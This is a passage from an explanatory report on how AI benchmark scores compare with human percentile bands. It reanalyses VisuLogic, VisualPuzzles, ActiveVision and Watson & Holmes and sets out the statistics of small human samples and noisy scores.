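The standard deviation of 1.5 points is also much smaller than the differences between people, because it describes an average over 112 rules and averaging cancels out most of the individual variation. Multiplying by √112 gives a typical standard deviation of about 16 points among the people who learned any one rule. So "83.5 ± 1.5" does not mean that most people scored between 82% and 85%.

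The researchers then made a more informative comparison by checking, for each rule, how the model did against the median person and whether it fell into the bottom quarter of human scores. GPT-4 was never in the bottom quarter on the 34 simpler rules, which combine features of a single object with words like "and", "or" and "not". It was in the bottom quarter on about 24% of the 78 harder rules, most of which depend on the other objects in the set. Over all 112 rules, GPT-4 was in the bottom quarter 17.0% of the time and Gemma-7b 12.5%. People picked at random, one for each rule, were in the bottom quarter 18.3% of the time on average.

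GPT-4 scored below the threshold based on the average, but it ranked among the weakest quarter of people about as often as a randomly chosen person did. The second comparison is more useful for judging whether a model learns rules about as well as an ordinary person.

### When the model is close to the human average

*VisuLogic* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 four-option puzzles about shapes, such as working out how a pattern continues or what a flat figure looks like when folded. In the study, 100 graduate students in science and engineering each answered 10 random questions, with two to five minutes per question. Together, they got 51.4% right. The best model without special training for the benchmark got 28.1%, barely above the 24.9% from random guessing.

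In April 2025, the human average was enough to show that the models had made almost no progress on these puzzles. Since then, their scores have moved much closer to that average. *Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 43.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.8%, and the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists Seed2.0 Pro at 47.4%. The highest score in *Vis2State* is 49.1%, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached using the paper's own system. That system lets a model crop and measure parts of the image and write programs to solve the puzzle.

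Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 6.6 points below the average, could be worse than nearly all of the students or just a bit below the middle, depending on how much the students differ in ability, which the published figure doesn't show. The table below gives the percentile ranks the models would have if the students' true accuracies followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of either 5 or 15 points. Both standard deviations are invented for illustration.

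| Model | VisuLogic accuracy | Percentile rank if the standard deviation is 5 | Percentile rank if it is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.8% | 9 | 33 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 47.4% | 21 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Vis2State | 49.1% | 32 | 44 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would rank near the bottom of the student group with the smaller spread, but with the larger one it would do better than a third of the students.

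The original human data can't resolve this because 10 questions per student are too few, just as five puzzles per person were in the ARC study. Even if every student had the same 51.4% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would put the 5th percentile score at 30% and the 95th at 80%.

Percentiles of the total score would also leave out differences between types of puzzle. DeepSeek with Vis2State scores 47.9% on puzzles about quantities, above the human average of 45.3%, but only 39.8% on puzzles about three-dimensional space, where the human average is 52.7%. For a model this uneven, separate human figures for each type of puzzle may be more useful than a band for the whole benchmark.

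Later papers may omit percentiles that the original paper reported. Jin and colleagues compare models' scores on VisualPuzzles with only the 50th percentile of human scores, although the original paper also gives the 5th and 95th.

### When the gap is very wide

On some benchmarks, people do so much better than models that it hardly matters how the human scores are summarized. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced one such benchmark, ActiveVision. Its 85 items require looking back and forth across a realistic image, for example to follow a rope through a tangle or count the patches of cloth that match a template. Three people answered all the items and scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%. The best model working without tools, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

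The lowest, average, median and highest human scores all lead to the same conclusion. The three people's scores differed by only three items, so their order may reflect little more than a few slips. Models did much better when they could write and run their own image-processing code, but the best of these systems, Claude Code with the Fable 5 model, reached only 50.6%.

Scores from three people can't show that nearly everyone would do this well. If one adult in five scored below 50%, a random sample of three adults would include none of them about half the time (0.8³, or 51%). The stronger reason to expect high scores from most people is that the tasks require patience and normal eyesight rather than any special skill. It would be surprising if many attentive adults could follow the rope only one time in ten.

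*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) found another wide gap between people and AI models. Its benchmark asks about things that an image or video implies without showing, such as why someone has stopped running after a bus. Twenty annotators scored 93.1% between them, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Human scores are high partly because the researchers kept only questions that passed three rounds of review, 522 of the original 3,466, and rejected any on which people disagreed about the answer. This leaves little room for people's scores to differ, so percentiles would add less than they do on VisuLogic.

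A single average is therefore reasonable while models score far below almost everyone, but that gap can close quickly. On the benchmark from Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. ActiveVision's published results don't include any GPT-6 model, so the gap there may already be smaller than it was in July. If a model reaches 90% on either benchmark, readers will want to know how many people score below 90%, and neither a pooled figure nor three individual scores is enough to estimate that well.

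Researchers can prepare for this by testing more people at the start. The ActiveVision participants each took between 31 and 69 minutes to finish all 85 items. At that pace, 20 people would need about 10 to 23 hours in total, a modest amount of work compared with building the benchmark.

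## What did VisualPuzzles show by placing models below the 5th percentile?

VisualPuzzles is one of the few reasoning benchmarks released with human percentiles. In 2025, Song and colleagues reported that every AI model they tested had a total score below the 5th percentile of human scores. On three of the five kinds of puzzle, however, at least one model reached the 5th percentile, and later models have scored well within the human band.

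### The puzzles and the volunteers

Song and colleagues wanted to test reasoning without testing specialist knowledge. When a model gets a physics question wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model didn't know the relevant law or couldn't work out how to apply it. VisualPuzzles therefore uses puzzles that people can solve with common sense and the information provided. Each of its 1,168 items has an image, a question and four options, so the chance level is 25%.

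The researchers translated 224 puzzles from the logic test in the Chinese civil service exam and took 210 from textbooks and websites. The other 734 reuse material from three existing image benchmarks, in some cases with new questions. Annotators sorted the puzzles into five categories and timed themselves solving them. They rated a puzzle easy if it took less than a minute, and hard if it took more than five minutes or they gave up.

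| Category | What the solver has to do | Puzzles | Hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Follow or devise a step-by-step procedure | 262 | 9 |
| Analogical | Compare the relationships between pairs of things | 211 | 10 |
| Deductive | Draw a conclusion from given premises | 200 | 23 |
| Inductive | Work out a general rule from a pattern | 209 | 127 |
| Spatial | Picture or manipulate shapes, distances and directions | 286 | 9 |

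Difficulty is very uneven across puzzle types. Inductive puzzles make up 127 of the 178 hard ones, so a low score on induction is partly due to harder puzzles.

To check that the puzzles required little knowledge, the researchers had GPT-4o list the facts needed to solve 50 of them, and two people corrected the lists. The puzzles needed 1.1 facts on average, compared with 3.9 for 50 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. Many models also correctly answered more than 90% of questions about the facts needed for VisualPuzzles, so missing knowledge can't explain most of their mistakes.

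The human scores come from 70 college-level volunteers. Each answered a random subset of the 1,168 puzzles without external tools or the internet, taking 78 seconds per puzzle on average. The 5th percentile score was 57.5%, the 50th was 75.0%, and the 95th was 89.3%.

VisualPuzzles tested each model with up to two prompts and reported the higher score. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked the model to think step by step. The prompt made a big difference for some models. GPT-4o scored 34.0% when it answered directly and 41.3% when it thought step by step.

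### Three gaps for one model

The best model in the study was OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 57.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 54.0% and o1 scored 51.8%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.3%. The best model with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 42.3%, and several small ones scored within three points of chance.

How far behind people was o4-mini? The answer depends on which people.

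| Human reference point | Human score | Gap to o4-mini | Extra puzzles o4-mini would need to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 57.5% | 0.5 points | About 6 |
| 50th percentile | 75.0% | 18.0 points | About 210 |
| 95th percentile | 89.3% | 32.3 points | About 377 |

The gap looks small when described as o4-mini falling six puzzles short of the human range, and large when described as the best volunteers solving over 50% more puzzles than the best model. Both descriptions are accurate, and readers can see how they fit together when given all three percentiles.

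Elsewhere in the paper, Song and colleagues compare the models with a single human score of 80.1%, which puts o4-mini 23.1 points behind. This score seems unlikely to be the volunteers' average. Given the published percentiles, an average that high would require nearly everyone in the lower half to have scored close to 75% and nearly everyone in the upper half close to 89%. It may come from a different calculation. The same row of the table gives the human score on MMMU as 88.6%, which is the score of that benchmark's best experts. Using this row to judge on which benchmark models were further behind people would therefore mean comparing them with two different kinds of human score.

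VisualPuzzles also describes the 5th percentile as the "worst human performance", which isn't quite right. Five percent of 70 people is 3.5, so about three of the volunteers scored below 57.5%, and o4-mini may have outscored some of them. In one place the paper puts all the models below the 4th percentile instead, but even then o4-mini could have beaten two people.

Because both models were below the band, the percentiles also hide how much better o4-mini was than GPT-4o, which solved about 180 fewer puzzles.

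### The claim about separate categories

The scores in Song and colleagues' table contradict their claim that the pattern of models scoring below the 5th percentile "holds across categories as well", that is, in each kind of reasoning.

| Category | Human 5th percentile | Human 50th percentile | Human 95th percentile | o4-mini | Best score by any model in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 68.1% | 88.0% | 100.0% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
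| Analogical | 25.0% | 66.0% | 100.0% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Deductive | 37.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Inductive | 0.0% | 50.0% | 81.6% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Spatial | 59.1% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 45.5% | 45.5% |

On analogies, o4-mini, o1, o3 and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than the median volunteer. On deduction, o4-mini scored 4.5 points below the median and more than twice the 5th-percentile score. Even Pangea-7B, a small open model that scored 31.3% overall, passed the 5th percentile on deduction with 38.5%.

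On induction, it was impossible for a model to score below the 5th percentile, because the 5th percentile was zero. Someone who picked options at random would be expected to get 25% and beat it easily. A score of zero on four-option puzzles is more likely to mean that a volunteer attempted only a few of them, or gave up, than that the volunteer was worse than a guesser. (A guesser would miss all of 5 puzzles about 24% of the time, but all of 20 only 0.3% of the time.)

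The claim does hold for algorithmic and spatial puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode came closest on algorithmic puzzles, missing the 5th percentile by less than a point. On spatial puzzles, o4-mini came closest but fell 13.6 points short, and the median volunteer got nearly twice as many right as o4-mini.

It may seem odd that o4-mini could be above the 5th percentile in three categories out of five and still below it overall. The reason is that different people are weak at different things. If one imaginary person scored at the 5th percentile in every category, their total would be the average of the five scores, weighted by the number of puzzles:

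(262 × 68.1 + 211 × 25.0 + 200 × 37.0 + 209 × 0.0 + 286 × 59.1) / 1,168 ≈ 40.6%

This is about 17 points lower than the actual 5th percentile of 57.5%. Hardly anyone does that badly in every category, since a volunteer who struggles with analogies will often make up for it on spatial puzzles. Luck also matters more within a category, where each person answered fewer puzzles, and some of it cancels out in the total. The category bands are therefore much wider than the overall band, and a model can get inside them much more easily.

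Relative to the volunteers, o4-mini's clearest weakness was spatial reasoning, where it scored 45.5%, 44.5 points below their median. Its lowest score was 33.0%, on inductive puzzles, but the volunteers also found those hard, and it was 17 points below their median. On analogies it scored above their median. These category percentiles don't match Song and colleagues' conclusion that models fall furthest short of people in analogical and inductive reasoning.

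Finer breakdowns of the scores rest on very few puzzles. For example, VisualPuzzles reports that the accuracy of Llama-3.2-90B, an open model from Meta, fell to 10% on hard analogies. The benchmark has only ten hard analogies, so the model got one right.

### Scores since April 2025

Models moved into the human band within a year. In February 2026, Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) reported 71.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 64.8% for Baidu's own model. In November 2026, Jin and colleagues listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73.5%, a figure they credit to *Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). They also tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which got 61.6% unaided and matched the human median of 75.0% with Vis2State, their system of image tools and code. GLM-5.3-Flash got 75.1% with the same system, about one puzzle more.

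The ranks below are rough guesses at where these scores would fall among the volunteers, based on the published percentiles and the assumption that human scores between the 5th and 50th percentiles follow a bell curve.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported by | Approximate percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 57.0% | Song and colleagues | Just under 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | Jin and colleagues | 10 |
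| ERNIE 5.0 | 64.8% | Baidu | 17 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.2% | Jin and colleagues | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.5% | Baidu | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | Jin and colleagues | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Vis2State | 75.0% | Jin and colleagues | 50 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.5 points higher than o4-mini, which had scored 15.7 points higher than GPT-4o. The earlier gain was slightly larger, but it was almost entirely below the band and would have moved a model past perhaps three of the 70 volunteers, while the later gain would have moved it past more than 20.

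Not every new model did well. Jin and colleagues list a score of 48.8% for a thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which came out a few months after o4-mini. They give no scores for any GPT-6 model, although they used GPT-6 Astra to help classify mistakes, so AI systems may have scored above the median.

Some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the puzzles rather than better reasoning. Many of the puzzles come from published exams, textbooks and benchmarks, and the whole set has been public since 2025, so developers may have trained newer models on some of them, deliberately or not. None of these results show how large that effect is. Giving new puzzles of the same kinds to both models and people would be a good test.

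Descriptions of the benchmark are out of date. The project page by Song and colleagues still says that no current model surpasses the 5th percentile. The summary of their 2026 conference version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), says that even strong models "still perform far below humans". That was a fair description of o4-mini but not of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 1.5 points below the human median.

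### The same model on both sides of the line

Since o4-mini missed the 5th percentile by only half a point, small differences in testing could have changed the headline result. The paper's own scores for GPT-4o vary by the same amount, with 41.1%, 41.3% and 41.6% listed in different places in its tables.

GPT-5 shows what can happen near the line. Baidu reports a score of 57.75% for it, just above the 5th percentile of 57.5%. Jin and colleagues list it at 57.3%, just below, using a figure from the developers of the Qwen3-VL model. Both figures are for GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to high. The difference is about five puzzles out of 1,168. (No whole number of correct answers gives exactly 57.75%, so Baidu may have averaged several runs.)

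Both reports suggest that GPT-5 scored about as well as the weakest 5% or so of the volunteers. The percentile is an estimate from 70 people, and another 70 would probably have moved it by more than half a point, so it would be silly to conclude from one report that GPT-5 reasons within the human range and from the other that it doesn't.

The disagreement over Gemini 2.5 Pro is more serious. Song and colleagues report a score of 49.5%, and Baidu reports 61.5%. The gap of about 140 puzzles is far too large to be due to chance, and it moves the model from well below the 5th percentile to roughly the 10th. Neither source explains it. Google updated the model during 2025, so the two teams may have tested different versions. They could also have used different prompts, allowed different amounts of reasoning before an answer, or handled unfinished answers differently. VisualPuzzles assigns a random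 option to any response with no final answer, so a model that often reached its output limit would lose many points without having chosen a wrong answer.

Most models don't vary this much between reports. Baidu gives the thinking version of Qwen3-VL 57.0%, for instance, and Jin and colleagues list it at 57.2%. But the Gemini result casts some doubt on the original finding. If the 2025 test setup lowered o4-mini's score by even one-tenth as much as it may have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's, o4-mini would otherwise have scored above the 5th percentile, and the claim that every model fell below it would have been false. The broader finding that models in April 2025 were well behind the typical volunteer still holds, because a correction of a point or two would barely change an 18-point gap.

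### A tie with the median volunteer

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Vis2State got the same total as the median volunteer, but in a very different way.

| Category | Human 50th percentile | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek with Vis2State | Difference between DeepSeek with Vis2State and the human median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 88.0% | 77.1% | 92.0% | +4.0 |
| Analogical | 66.0% | 63.0% | 76.3% | +10.3 |
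| Deductive | 80.0% | 83.5% | 92.5% | +12.5 |
| Inductive | 50.0% | 38.8% | 47.4% | −2.6 |
| Spatial | 90.0% | 47.6% | 66.4% | −23.6 |
| Overall | 75.0% | 61.6% | 75.0% | 0.0 |

The system was above the median in three categories and slightly below it on induction. On spatial puzzles it was nearly 24 points below, although it had at least passed the 5th percentile of 59.1%. The tie in the total is therefore partly a product of how many puzzles of each kind the researchers happened to collect. With more deductive puzzles and fewer spatial ones, the system would have beaten the median volunteer, and with the opposite mix it would have lost. (As with MMLU's expert estimate, the human column probably isn't the profile of any real person.)

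Without tools, DeepSeek scored 47.6% on spatial puzzles, only about two points more than o4-mini had in 2025, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 56.3%. Both scores are below the human 5th percentile for that category, though both models are above the 5th percentile overall. The claim that models trail nearly all people was too broad in 2025, but it was still true of these two models on spatial puzzles in November 2026. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are stronger overall and may exceed the 5th percentile on spatial puzzles, but Baidu reports only a total score for Gemini 3 Pro, and Jin and colleagues report only a total for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

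The conditions also differed. The volunteers averaged 78 seconds per puzzle without tools, while Vis2State let the model use its image tools and code for up to 22 rounds and 30 minutes per attempt. On a puzzle that asks for the shortest route through a grid, a program can check every route that a person would have to trace by eye. A volunteer who could program and had half an hour might also have scored above 75.0%. DeepSeek's 61.6% is the relevant score for comparing people and models without tools, and it is 13.4 points below the median.

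The 75.0% is still useful to an employer who wants puzzles solved and doesn't care whether the solver uses code, because the best available system is the right one to look at for that purpose. But the comparison is between an AI system with tools and people without them, so it can't show that the model reasons as well as the median volunteer.

On five other benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that earlier models with image tools did little better than the same models without them, because new mistakes on easy problems largely offset the gains on hard ones. Vis2State had this problem to a smaller extent. On VisualPuzzles, it solved 237 puzzles that DeepSeek had got wrong unaided, but failed on 80 that DeepSeek had got right.

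### Reasoning errors and seeing errors

A score below the 5th percentile on VisualPuzzles does not prove that a model reasons worse than nearly everyone, because the model may have misread the pictures. The puzzles require little knowledge, which helps separate reasoning from knowledge, but a solver still has to see each picture correctly. Most people do this without effort, while models often fail to.

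One VisualPuzzles item that Jin and colleagues discuss shows letters scattered on a grid and asks for the shortest walk that spells "WEEKLY". Working without tools, DeepSeek misread the positions of three letters, so its answer was wrong even though it added up the distances between the letters correctly (4 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 9 = 23).

Song and colleagues sorted 100 mistakes made by the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They classed 56% as reasoning errors, 21% as perception errors, and 17% as errors about space and orientation. Another 4% were misunderstandings of the text or image, and the model refused to answer in the remaining 2%.

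These shares are large enough to affect the comparison with people. Claude got 51.8% of all the puzzles wrong. If 21% of those mistakes came from misreading the image, and if Claude would have solved every one of those puzzles after reading it correctly, its score would have risen by about 10.9 points:

48.2 + 0.21 × 51.8 ≈ 59.1%

If Claude had solved every puzzle it got wrong through a perception error, it would have scored 59.1%, above the 5th percentile. This is a best case, since a model that sees a puzzle correctly can still reason badly about it. Perception errors alone could therefore explain why Claude fell below the 5th percentile, but not its full distance from the median of 75.0%, which is still about 16 points higher than 59.1%.

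The corresponding share was much higher for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 2026: Jin and colleagues attributed 54.8% of its 449 mistakes on VisualPuzzles to perception. Newer models may reason better, leaving misread images to account for a larger share of their remaining mistakes. However, the two studies used different categories and different judges. Song and colleagues counted spatial errors separately, while Jin and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash classify most of its own mistakes, with unclear cases going to GPT-6 Astra and then to the researchers. DeepSeek's classifications may be unreliable, since a model that misreads an image may not recognize the misreading as the cause of its mistake.

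Giving DeepSeek one kind of tool at a time provides stronger evidence. Tools for inspecting the image raised its score from 61.6% to 72.0%, while the ability to write and run code raised it only to 64.0%. With both it scored 73.5%, and the full Vis2State system, which also makes the model describe the puzzle's contents in writing, scored 75.0%. Cropping an image or measuring a colour doesn't give the model a method for solving the puzzle, so most of the gain probably came from seeing the puzzles more accurately. The code-only version could also work in several steps and check its results, so extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

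Perception problems might also help explain a result from 2025. Extra reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on MMMU from 71.8% to 75.0% but barely changed its score on VisualPuzzles, which was 48.3% without extra reasoning and 48.2% with it. Claude often tried alternative approaches and rechecked its work on VisualPuzzles, but doing so had no clear relationship with getting the right answer. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that its reasoning strategies don't carry over to this kind of puzzle. The model could also have misread the image at the start, in which case more reasoning wouldn't help. Both explanations are probably partly right, given that reasoning errors were the most common type.

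Another result seems to point to vision but is harder to interpret. On hard puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 58% right when the options were text and 20% when they were images. People got 73% and 40%. VisualPuzzles concludes that comparing several images adds difficulty. But 127 of the 145 hard puzzles with image options are inductive, while none of the 33 with text options are, so the drop could just as well come from induction being hard.

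For someone deciding whether to use a model to read floor plans or wiring diagrams, the percentile is informative as it stands, because a model that can't read a diagram is bad at these tasks whatever the reason. The cause matters for broader claims. If a model fails mainly because it misreads images, its score is weak evidence of how well it would reason through the same puzzle in words.

A model can also rank low and still be able to reason. o4-mini got 57.0% on puzzles where guessing gets 25%, which is too high to be luck, and it solved about three-quarters of the deductive puzzles. A model that scores near the 5th percentile may also differ from the people who scored there. A volunteer with a total of 57% could easily have been good at spatial puzzles and poor at analogies, the reverse of o4-mini, and some of the lowest scores may have come from volunteers who lost interest.

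The most direct way to separate seeing from reasoning would be to give the models an accurate written description of each image and measure how much their scores improved. If o4-mini then scored near the median, trouble seeing the images would explain most of its low rank, whereas a score still near 57% would make the case for weak reasoning much stronger. The descriptions would have to avoid hinting at the solution, which is easy for letters on a grid but much harder for a pattern whose rule the solver is supposed to notice.

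## How precise are percentiles taken from a few dozen people?

Sampling error and measurement noise can both make a percentile band from a few dozen people wrong. Sampling error comes from testing only some of the reference population, and measurement noise comes from giving each person only some of the items. Testing more people reduces sampling error but not measurement noise.

### Which people happened to take the test

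If researchers pick 70 people at random from a large population, each has a 5% chance of scoring below the population's true 5th percentile. The number who do so follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 70 × 0.05 = 3.5 and a standard deviation of √(70 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.8.

Under the binomial distribution, the probability that one to seven people in the group score below the true 5th percentile is about 95%. When that happens, the true 5th percentile lies between the lowest and eighth-lowest scores in the group. The range between those two scores is therefore a 95% confidence interval for the 5th percentile, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

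That is a wide range. If the scores of the 70 VisualPuzzles volunteers roughly follow a bell curve, the lowest would be near 52% and the eighth-lowest near 63%. With another 70 volunteers, the 5th percentile could easily have been 55% or 61% instead of 57.5%. Either change is much larger than the half point by which OpenAI's o4-mini fell short of the 5th percentile.

Smaller groups may not include anyone from the bottom 5%. The chance that none of *n* people falls below the true 5th percentile is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 people. A group needs at least 59 people to have a 95% chance of including someone below it. The same is true of the top 5%.

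Percentiles near the ends are less certain than the average because few people score there. The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance between it and the true value. For a percentile, it is approximately

√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*) / *f*

where *q* is the percentile as a fraction and *f* measures how densely scores are packed around it. On a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, this comes to about 2.1 × *s*/√*n* for the 5th percentile, compared with *s*/√*n* for the average. Estimating the 5th percentile as precisely as the average therefore takes about 4.5 times as many people.

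The table shows 95% margins of error for scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The formula is rough for a group as small as 20.

| People tested | Chance that nobody is below the true 5th percentile | Margin for the average | Margin for the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | ±4.4 points | ±9 points |
| 70 | 3% | ±2.3 points | ±5.0 points |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | ±1.4 points | ±2.9 points |
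| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | ±0.6 points | ±1.3 points |

### How few items each person answered

Someone who would get 75% of all possible items right in the long run won't get exactly 75% on a short test. If their true accuracy is *p* and they answer *k* randomly chosen items, their score has a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*)

With *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 20, this is 9.7 points. A group of people who all had exactly the same ability would therefore spread out, with 90% of them between roughly 59% and 91%. (Scores on 20 items come in steps of 5 points, so the 5th and 95th percentile scores would be 60% and 90%.)

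That is nearly the same as the published VisualPuzzles band of 57.5% to 89.3%. If each volunteer answered 20 puzzles, noise could have produced the band without any difference in ability between them.

In describing the human tests, Song and colleagues don't say how many puzzles each volunteer answered, so nobody outside the study can tell how much of the band is noise. Their appendix on human annotation covers only how people labelled the puzzles by difficulty and category.

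Two details suggest that the test was short, though. Volunteers took 78 seconds per puzzle on average, so 20 puzzles would have taken 26 minutes and 100 would have taken over two hours, which is a lot to ask of someone unpaid. And the 5th percentile on inductive puzzles was 0%, well below the chance level.

If every volunteer had a 50% chance of solving each inductive puzzle, matching the published median, the share who missed all k of their inductive puzzles would be 0.5ᵏ. That is about 6% with four puzzles and 3% with five, so a 5th percentile of zero fits about four inductive puzzles per person. Inductive puzzles make up 18% of the benchmark, so a random subset with four of them would have about 22 puzzles in total. Even if everyone had guessed, with a 25% chance of being right each time, the 5th percentile would be zero only if each person had ten or fewer inductive puzzles (0.75¹⁰ is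 5.6%), or at most about 56 puzzles in total.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a few volunteers who gave up on inductive puzzles could also have scored zero on a longer test. But if each volunteer had about four inductive puzzles, the inductive percentiles are close to useless for ranking people. With four puzzles, a volunteer whose true accuracy was 50% could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and chance alone would give that score a standard deviation of 25 points.

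### Removing the noise from a band

Luck on a test is largely unrelated to ability, so the variances (squared standard deviations) of the two add up:

observed variance = ability variance + noise variance

Researchers who know how many items each person answered can calculate the noise variance and subtract it. The VisualPuzzles band is 31.8 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9.7 on a bell curve. With 50 puzzles each, the noise would have a standard deviation of 6.1, leaving

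√(9.7² − 6.1²) ≈ 7.5 points

for real differences in ability. A bell curve centred on the median of 75% with this standard deviation has a band from about 63% to 87%, compared with the published 57.5% to 89.3%. The table repeats the calculation for other test lengths.

| Puzzles per person | Time at 78 seconds each | Standard deviation of the noise | Band for people of identical ability | VisualPuzzles band after correction |
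|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 minutes | 9.7 points | 59% to 91% | No spread left |
| 30 | 39 minutes | 7.9 points | 62% to 88% | 66% to 84% |
| 50 | 65 minutes | 6.1 points | 65% to 85% | 63% to 87% |
| 100 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 4.3 points | 68% to 82% | 61% to 89% |
| 200 | 4 hours 20 minutes | 3.1 points | 70% to 80% | 60% to 90% |

The corrected bands are approximate. The published scores spread further below the median than above it, and keeping that shape would put the 50-puzzle band at about 61% to 86%. The 5th and 95th percentiles also have sampling error, which the correction can't remove.

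Noise in the volunteers' scores makes weak models look closer to human performance than they are. Some volunteers at the bottom of the ranking were ordinary solvers who got an unlucky set of puzzles, and their scores pull the 5th percentile down towards the models. If each volunteer had attempted 50 puzzles, o4-mini would be at about the 1st percentile of ability instead of just under the 5th, and 4 to 6 points below the band instead of half a point.

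Noise makes strong models look less exceptional, because some of the people who outscore them were lucky. A model that scored 87% would be at about the 89th percentile of the uncorrected curve but the 95th after correction. The median hardly changes, since good and bad luck roughly cancel out there. Test length therefore affects a claim that a model matches the typical volunteer much less than a claim about the 5th or 95th percentile.

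The corrected band is the fairer comparison for o4-mini, which answered all 1,168 puzzles. Noise in its score has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points, so luck could change its score much less than it could change a volunteer's.

### Five players and a bell curve

Researchers sometimes report a model's percentile rank even when the model outscored everyone they tested. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) turns a detective board game into a reasoning benchmark. The solver reads the introduction to a case, visits locations one at a time for clues, and answers the questions again after each visit. An AI grader gives each answer 0 to 3 points. The overall score weights the final answers and the average over the whole case equally, so it rewards solving the case early.

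Five computer science undergraduates at University College London each worked through 11 cases with 37 questions in total. The median case took 59 minutes, so a typical player would have spent about 11 hours. Their overall scores were 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.10 and o3-pro scored 2.14.

Both models beat all five players, so we can't tell from the ranking alone how many other students would have beaten them. Leelawat and Griffin assumed that human scores follow a bell curve, fitted one to the five players' scores, and used it to estimate the models' percentiles. They placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile and o3-pro at the 99th, and concluded that both were in the top 5% of human scores.

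Some of that result comes from treating the five players as the entire population. The published percentiles match a standard deviation of 0.31, which comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by five. Dividing by four, as statisticians normally do with a sample of five, gives 0.35 and moves GPT-5 from the 98th percentile to the 97th.

Neuropsychologists often have a similar problem when they compare one patient with a small control group. In *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of someone who experiences tastes when hearing words, the researchers used a modified *t*-test that John Crawford and David Howell had developed. They explain that with fewer than 50 controls, the ordinary method makes an individual look more unusual than they are, because it ignores the uncertainty in the controls' standard deviation. *Improving the Ability to Write Persuasive Texts in a Boy with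 Autism* describes the test as a method for control groups as small as ten or fewer. The formula is

*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s* × √((*n* + 1)/*n*))

where *x* is the individual's score, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the *n* controls. Researchers then find the percentile from the *t*-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a bell curve. For GPT-5,

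*t* = (2.10 − 1.43) / (0.35 × √1.2) ≈ 1.74

which corresponds to the 92nd percentile. The same calculation puts o3-pro at the 93rd. On this estimate, neither model is in the top 5%.

The percentile is also very uncertain. Leelawat and Griffin estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. They resampled the players, questions and model runs, and got a 95% interval from the 86th to the 100th percentile for GPT-5. Their conclusion therefore uses the more cautious "top 14%", although their abstract still has approximately the top 5%. For GPT-4.1, which they placed at the 53rd percentile, the interval ran from 0 to 91, so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative.

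Even those intervals are probably too narrow. A bootstrap of five players cannot draw anyone who scores above 1.80 or below 0.89, and drawing the same player twice makes people look more alike than they are. Resampling only the players gave GPT-5 an interval from 93 to 100. A standard calculation that still assumes a bell curve, but allows for error in both the average and the standard deviation, gives about 63 to above 99.

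Five scores are too few to test properly whether a bell curve is reasonable, but they can show how much the percentile depends on one person. Without the lowest-scoring player, the same method would move GPT-4.1 from the 53rd percentile to the 27th. That player's score may partly reflect effort. Players who spent longer on the cases tended to score higher, and Leelawat and Griffin suggest that paying double to the winner of each case may have discouraged those who thought they had little chance. Scores from a mixture of people who tried hard and people who gave up wouldn't necessarily follow a bell curve.

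Without an assumption about the shape of the score distribution, beating five people out of five is weak evidence. If GPT-5 were better than only 55% of such students, it would still beat a random five of them about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The result therefore rules out only ranks below about the 55th percentile, at 95% confidence. To support "top 5%" at the same confidence without that assumption, GPT-5 would have to outscore every student in a sample of at least 59.

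The study is more convincing about improvement among the models, a comparison that doesn't depend on the five players. GPT-4o scored 1.10 and GPT-5 scored 2.10 on the same questions, a much bigger difference than the estimated uncertainty of 0.17 in a single run's score.

### Intervals around percentile ranks
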